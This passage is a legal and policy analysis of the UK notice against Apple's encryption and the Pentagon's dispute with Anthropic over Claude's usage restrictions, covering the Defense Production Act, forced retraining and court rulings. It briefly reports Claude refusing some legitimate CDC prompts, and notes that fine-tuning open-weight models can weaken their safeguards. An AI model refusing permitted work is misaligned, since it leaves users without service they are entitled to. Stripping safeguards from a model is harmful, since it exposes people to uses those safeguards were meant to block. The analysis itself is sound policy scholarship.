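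On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri say no court had confirmed such an order against the government's wishes before. The Home Office had argued that confirmation would damage national security, and its witness said ministers and officials had consistently refused to comment. But The Times had cited Home Office sources, and the Financial Times had quoted senior officials. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) recounts that the government said it had investigated and found no source, but gave no details. The judges inferred that officials had authorized the briefings and found that adversaries would learn nothing significant from confirmation.

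Even after the ruling, the notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) issued two further judgments that the public cannot read, one of which Apple cannot read either.

### Is the access worth the risk?

After the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin that judges can already authorize searches of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that "the online world is no different". By this account, Apple had helped the police for years and the notice only required it to remain able to. The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety. That argument has some force, because investigators with a warrant could get iCloud backups from Apple before Advanced Data Protection existed, and the new feature removed that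 access without a vote in Parliament.

The objection to keeping such an ability for the police is that others will try to exploit it too. Hackers have already targeted systems built for lawful access. In late 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone carriers and copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will, citing the growing number of data breaches.

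Standard iCloud accounts already carry some of this risk, since Apple holds their keys. The notice therefore most harms people who want to avoid that risk, such as journalists or dissidents. It helps investigators only with suspects who would otherwise have turned the feature on, and the government has not published how many there are.

Because a statute expressly provides for such help, the British government avoided the argument it would have faced under the All Writs Act over whether a court may order it at all. In its second claim, Apple still disputes whether that statute can be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. If the reported date of the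 second notice is right, the notice will lapse in September 2027 unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds to it.

The statute also did not make Apple keep selling the feature with a hidden way around it. Pym's order would have left every iPhone's safeguards in place and added a tool for defeating them. In Britain, Apple removed the safeguard instead, and customers could see that it was gone while the law barred Apple from telling them why. As of 21 November 2026, the feature was still closed to new British users, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

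## Can the US government make an AI developer remove a model's safeguards?

For AI models, the United States has no equivalent of the British notice. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits on the military use of Claude. It relied on its bargaining power as a customer, then threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law for directing industry toward national defense. It did not invoke the act, and instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the company from specified government work. Two courts have since disagreed about the label, but neither has ruled on whether the government can order Anthropic to change the model.

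### What the Pentagon wanted

Since March 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used versions of Claude made for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate software watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that forbids certain uses. In the government version, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy is purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

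By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract, which conflicted with both restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

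Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Officials also worried about reliability. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. But Michael also recalled Anthropic saying that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. Any military would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, whatever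 the merits of the two restrictions.

At the end of the meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letters, dated 3 March, made Anthropic the first American company to be designated this way, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

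The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that the government could not do without Claude and the other that Claude was too dangerous to keep. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The day after the ultimatum, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) analyzed what the government could demand under Title I, which contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

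The priority power, which is the one agencies use regularly, lets the president require a company to fill a defense order before anyone else's. If it were applied to Claude, the government would get the same service as other customers, but sooner.

Two other powers go further. The president can require a company to accept and perform a contract if he finds it capable of doing so. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used these powers to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the coronavirus pandemic it redirected medical supplies. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to define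 its limits.

The Biden administration had already used the DPA to make AI companies report on training and safety tests. That makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the reporting rules relied on Title VII, a different part of the Act that lets the government gather information.

Title I is also temporary. The extension in force at the time of the ultimatum ran only through September 2026, so any later order would require another extension from Congress. As of February, Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI, and Rozenshtein considers that lack of rules the deeper cause of the dispute.

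### The same model without the restrictions

Hegseth's ultimatum concerned contract terms. Unlike Apple, Anthropic would have had nothing to build.

The government could argue that Claude without usage restrictions is the same product, with the same capabilities, on different terms. The Act's language about conditions seems to allow for that. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a Claude without them. The regulations partly support Anthropic, because by default a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the Commerce Department can override both defaults.

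Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, for the view that neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. The facts in the California case also favor the government. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the Pentagon, and the two remaining limits had no technical effect on the model, so deleting them seems unlikely to create a new product.

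### Retraining the model

Deleting contract terms would not stop Claude from refusing tasks it had learned to refuse in training. The government had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic voluntarily worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Without such cooperation, the government might try to order retraining, which is further training to change what the model will do.

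A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe the DPA lets the government force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He disagrees, and says such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". Rozenshtein also cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

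The agencies' reading is the main contrary view, and it has some support in the text. The Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, and the government could argue that retraining a model qualifies. The major questions doctrine also fits less naturally with a law whose purpose is to let presidents direct private production. But the Act mentions neither retraining nor removing safeguards, so a court that required clear authority for either would not find it there.

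Rozenshtein calls the FBI's attempts to compel Apple the closest analogy to forced retraining. The government would have a stronger legal case under the DPA, because that law expressly grants a power to compel, while the All Writs Act only fills procedural gaps. But courts might still be reluctant to make a company build something that fundamentally conflicts with its product, and Rozenshtein points to Orenstein's refusal to order Apple's help in New York.

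That ruling may help Anthropic less than the similar facts suggest, because it rested on Congress having declined to give courts the power the government wanted. Congress did grant a power to compel companies in the DPA, so the dispute would be over how far that power extends. Apple's objection to creating a new tool applies better to Anthropic, because it depends on what the company would have to make, not on which statute the government uses.

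### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to one of them, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
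| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | The government had to give notice first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

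In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation on 26 March, but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. Her August ruling made the result final. She found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, which blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among other things. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

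Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, accepted that judges may review national security decisions and that companies may criticize the government or decline its business.

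The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the danger of judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's analysis, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a company that openly enforces a usage restriction can be a supply-chain risk.

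Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage", and she read it as aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation.

Both courts can be right about the statutes, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree more directly about motive. Lin found that refusing the contract term would not by itself have led to the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found that the refusal was the reason for the exclusion.

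On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

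If the September decision stands, the government has less need for the DPA, because it can use the 2018 law to make keeping a safeguard expensive, though not to force a developer to remove one. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, including a ban on business with contractors, which Lin set aside, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Control as a reason to compel and a reason to exclude

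In 2016 the Justice Department cited Apple's continuing control over iPhone software as a reason to demand its help. In 2026 Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" as a reason to remove Claude. (A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves.) These positions don't strictly contradict each other. The FBI needed one job from the only company that seemed able to do it, while the Pentagon depended on a service and feared that its supplier might interfere.

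But Anthropic has less control over an installed model than Apple has over a phone. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. The government eventually backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

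The D.C. Circuit answered that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. This is a fair point about future models. The government told Lin that Anthropic could "surreptitiously" build its own moral and policy judgments into a new version. She replied that nothing in the record explained why the Pentagon's testing would miss this.

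The same worry would make forced retraining unattractive. The FBI could have checked GovtOS by testing whether it accepted passcode guesses without adding delays or erasing the phone's data. A model does far more, so it would be harder to check. Officials who do not trust Anthropic to train the next Claude would have little reason to trust a version the company retrained under protest.

### Would forced retraining compel speech?

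Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects what Anthropic says publicly about AI safety, but neither decided whether training a model is speech.

Rozenshtein sets out the argument that forcing a developer to remove a model's safeguards might be compelled speech. If a developer makes editorial choices when it trains a model, forcing it to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance makes it express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of social media posts is protected expression. Several justices were skeptical about how far that principle extends, and Rozenshtein regards the question as unsettled.

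The government could repeat its 2016 argument that it cares about what the software does, not what it expresses. That argument is weaker for a chatbot than for GovtOS, because people read a chatbot's words and the developer trains it partly to shape what it says. The argument is stronger for the two uses in dispute, because when a model picks targets or sorts through surveillance data, its output is closer to the working of a machine than to an opinion. Anthropic's speech claim might therefore be weakest for the safeguards it most wanted to keep.

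### Copies and substitutes

Each signed copy of GovtOS would have run on only one phone. A retrained model has no natural limit like this, because its weights are a file that can be copied, and anyone with a copy can use it for many different tasks. A court could order the government to use the model for only one purpose, but that would be another usage restriction, this time on the government.

The government could also demand the weights and do the retraining itself. That would resemble the Justice Department's suggestion in 2016 that Apple hand over its source code and signing key. Neither court considered such a demand.

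The Pentagon may not need Anthropic's help. Only Apple could sign software for Farook's phone, although a vendor eventually found another way in. The Pentagon, by contrast, can buy from other AI developers, several of which had reportedly agreed to its terms by February, at least for unclassified work. It can also download a publicly available open-weight model and train it further, which can weaken the model's safeguards. Under the New York Telephone test, these alternatives would make it hard to show that Anthropic's help was necessary. The DPA is less demanding because it largely lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate."

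Substitutes may not be good enough, though. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in April, weeks after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. A government that wants a particular model still has a reason to pressure its developer.

The government can also pressure a developer to restrict its models further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Pentagon had wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude, while the Commerce Department restricted who could have Anthropic's models. A government that can delay a release can bargain for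 stronger or weaker safeguards without asking a court to order a change to the model.
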